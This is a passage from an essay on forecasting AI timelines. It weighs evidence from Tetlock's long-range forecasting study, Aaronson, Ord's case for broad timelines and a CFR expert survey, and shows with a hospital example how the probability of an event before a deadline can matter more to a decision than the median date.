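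The nuclear specialists did well. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and 9% to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. But specialists in border disputes were no better than non-specialists, and errors about borders grew about 2.5 times as fast over time as errors about nuclear weapons.

So ten-year forecasts aren't always hopeless, and expertise sometimes helps. But the study is much weaker evidence about AI forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid. They had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The nuclear specialists did better, they suggest, because the science of building a bomb is much better defined than the causes of a border change, but nobody knows how to build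 AGI in comparable detail.

The closest parallel to AI in the study is a question about the use of nuclear weapons in combat, which had not happened since 1945. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that it would happen within ten years, and the non-specialists gave 13%. It didn't happen, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in those ten years, the non-specialists would have scored better, even though everyone's reasoning would have been the same. Someone who has called dangerous AI unlikely every year since 2015 has a similar kind of record, because it looks excellent for as long as dangerous AI has not arrived.

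The study also found that people often add up risk over time incorrectly. An event with a 10% chance of happening in five years has a 19% chance in ten years and a 41% chance in 25 if the risk stays constant. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than constant risk implies. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 15% chance within five years should check their ten-year figure, which would be about 28% at constant risk and higher if the risk is growing.

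### What ignorance permits

Even if nobody can forecast AI ten years ahead with much accuracy, it is a mistake to assume that nothing dramatic will happen. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes making this mistake in *On being wrong about AI* (2023). In a 2009 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that it might take thousands of years. He thought of this as radical uncertainty and described it as being "in the exponent".

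A forecaster who is unsure of even the order of magnitude of AI's arrival time can't be confident that the next ten years are safe. Suppose that in 2009 she thought AI equally likely to arrive in 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000. She could honestly say that it might take thousands of years, but she would also be giving it a 25% chance of arriving within ten years and a 50% chance within a hundred. These figures depend on where she starts and ends the scale, so they aren't a real estimate.

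Aaronson still doesn't know of any principle that would have let him predict what happened. He thinks he erred in putting the burden of proof only on people who expected dramatic change. He concludes that "one must never use radical ignorance as an excuse to default" to the guess that everything will stay much the same.

Some of his readers disagreed. Mark Srednicki replied that the 2009 view was still correct and that he had seen no sign that human-level AI was close. He proposed testing whether an AI could find a known proof about how prime numbers thin out, given only the elementary facts it needs. He added that ChatGPT hadn't even learned to multiply. Less than three years later, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a much harder question about primes.

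Another reader, Misha Belkin, recalled that in 2010 he and his colleagues thought they understood the theory of machine learning fairly well. The theory suggested that such progress was impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. A forecaster who relied on it would have been as wrong as Aaronson, despite having better reasons for expecting little change.

Ignorance doesn't support confidence in an early date either. In the example with the four ranges, AI has a 75% chance of taking more than ten years.

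### Testing "not within ten years"

People who say that AI won't become dangerous within ten years rarely give a probability. If they mean "probably not", they could still put the chance of danger at 40%, which isn't reassuring. A reassuring forecast needs something like 95% confidence, which leaves a 5% chance of danger over the ten years, or about half a percent a year.

It is hard to justify 95% confidence that dangerous AI is more than ten years away, even with a method that favours late dates. Laplace's rule, applied to seventy years of AI research without AGI, gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, and AGI is much harder to achieve than a single dangerous ability.

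A sceptic therefore needs strong evidence that danger is far off. Moving from 70% to 95% confidence that dangerous AI is more than ten years away requires an observation that is about eight times as likely if that claim is true as if it is false. Invented biographies are much weaker evidence, because we should expect them whether danger is near or far. If they were 1.1 times as likely in the "far" case, they would raise confidence from 70% to only 72%.

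Better evidence would be several years in which developers spent far more on computing and training but their models got no better at dangerous tasks. AISI's results from December suggest that models are instead getting better at attacking computer networks. A treaty that stopped the largest training runs, with inspectors to enforce it, would also count as evidence. A proof that current methods can't produce some ability might count too, though Belkin's experience is a reason to check its assumptions carefully.

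Confidence that AGI will arrive by 2036 has to meet the same standard. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that progress on checkable tasks continues, an 80% chance that the skills then carry over to messy work, and an 85% chance that no war, shortage or deliberate pause gets in the way. Each figure is high, but the chance that all three hold is only 61%.

### The case for broad timelines

Toby Ord thinks most people should hold broad timelines, with probability spread over a wide range of years, rather than short or long ones. One of his reasons in *Broad Timelines* is that well-informed people disagree so much. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume they understand the matter better than many equally capable people, some of whom have expertise they lack. His other reason is that forecasters' own distributions are wide, including those of people known for predicting early dates.

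Ord suggests averaging several experts' distributions as a reasonable start. Averaging those of A and B, the two illustrative forecasters from the beginning, gives a 21% chance that AI arrives by 2029, a 51% chance that it arrives by 2036, and about a 22% chance that it arrives after 2050 or never. The average still depends on whom we include, and adding a few of the AI researchers from the 2023 survey would move it later.

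He also warns against two misuses of uncertainty. The first is to pick whichever plausible date suits one's plans, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The second is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up, which may not happen until the event is under way.

One reader objected that Ord's milestones are too vague to settle anything. Ord mentions AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. The reader argued that these could arrive years apart, and that people might dispute for years whether any of them had arrived.

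Ord accepted that the milestones are vague, but he knows of no precise ones that people could use to judge when their plans need to have produced results. The answer to a precise question, such as when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs, would depend on the hardest few jobs, including some that people might keep for legal reasons. This answers the objection for someone making plans, but anyone grading Ord's forecast in 2038 would still face the difficulty Muehlhauser had with the "high-IQ machines" of 1964. Forecasters could plan around a loose target and also publish precise forecasts of smaller steps, which other people could check sooner.

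A single average can mislead, as a survey about 2035 shows. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal, 2026) reports 362 responses from foreign-policy experts to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The experts forecast who will be able to build the most advanced AI, which affects how many people could misuse it. They did not forecast when AGI will arrive. On a scale from 0 (two or three actors) to 100 (dozens), 46% expected the ability to stay concentrated and 54% expected it to spread.

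Only 10% chose a number between 40 and 60, so an average near the middle would describe a future that few expect. CFR thinks the two camps probably have incompatible views of how AI will develop. One expects progress to keep depending on huge, expensive computers, and the other expects new methods to make advanced AI cheap. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over.

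The respondents mostly reported low confidence in their forecasts, but they agreed much more about governments. Over 80% expected the rules for AI to be fragmented in 2035, and only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep up with the technology. They could still be making the same mistake, especially as 84% of those who gave a location were in North America.

### Deciding without a date

Many decisions depend on the chance that an event will happen before some deadline, and a forecast's median date may be irrelevant to them. Suppose a hospital group will replace its computer network at the end of 2031. It could pay $10 million for a backup system that would keep its wards running if an AI-driven attack shut down the network before then. In that case, the backup would save $100 million. The group asks two forecasters when to expect such an attack.

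| | Forecaster C | Forecaster D |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of an attack | 2034 | 2045 |
| Chance by the end of 2031 | 5% | 15% |
| Expected saving from the backup | $5 million | $15 million |
| Cost of the backup | $10 million | $10 million |

The backup is worth buying if the chance of an attack by the end of 2031 is above 10%. The group should therefore buy it if it believes D but not if it believes C, even though D's median is eleven years later than C's. C is fairly sure that the attack will come soon after the new network is in place, while D is very unsure and so gives more probability to the next five years. If D is right, there is still an 85% chance that the group will never need the backup, and the purchase may then look like a waste.

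The same five years can matter much less to another decision. Ord considered whether to write a book that would take about five years to have an effect. He gives AI a 20% chance of transforming the world before then, so the book keeps about 80% of its original value and may still be the best use of his time. One reader replied that most people working on AI risk should still focus on early dates, because the danger is greater if AI comes soon and fewer people are working on the risk now than will be later. That reader gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, which would halve the book's value if automation made the book useless.

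Sarma and colleagues point out that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any precaution if the imagined loss is big enough. On paper, a 0.1% chance of losing $100 billion justifies spending $100 million on prevention, but nobody can measure whether the true chance is 0.1% or a hundredth of that. Precautions also do harm that is harder to see than a disaster, such as preventing research or imposing rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The hospital's decision is easier because the cost is specific and the probability is well above the break-even point.

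Sarma and colleagues recommend spending first on things that would be useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as government staff who can test AI systems. For other measures, the right time to act depends on how much warning there will be. Governments can adjust some retraining programmes as jobs disappear, provided the programmes already exist. Security measures can't wait for visible damage, so Sarma and colleagues think these should be planned around the shorter of the plausible timelines.
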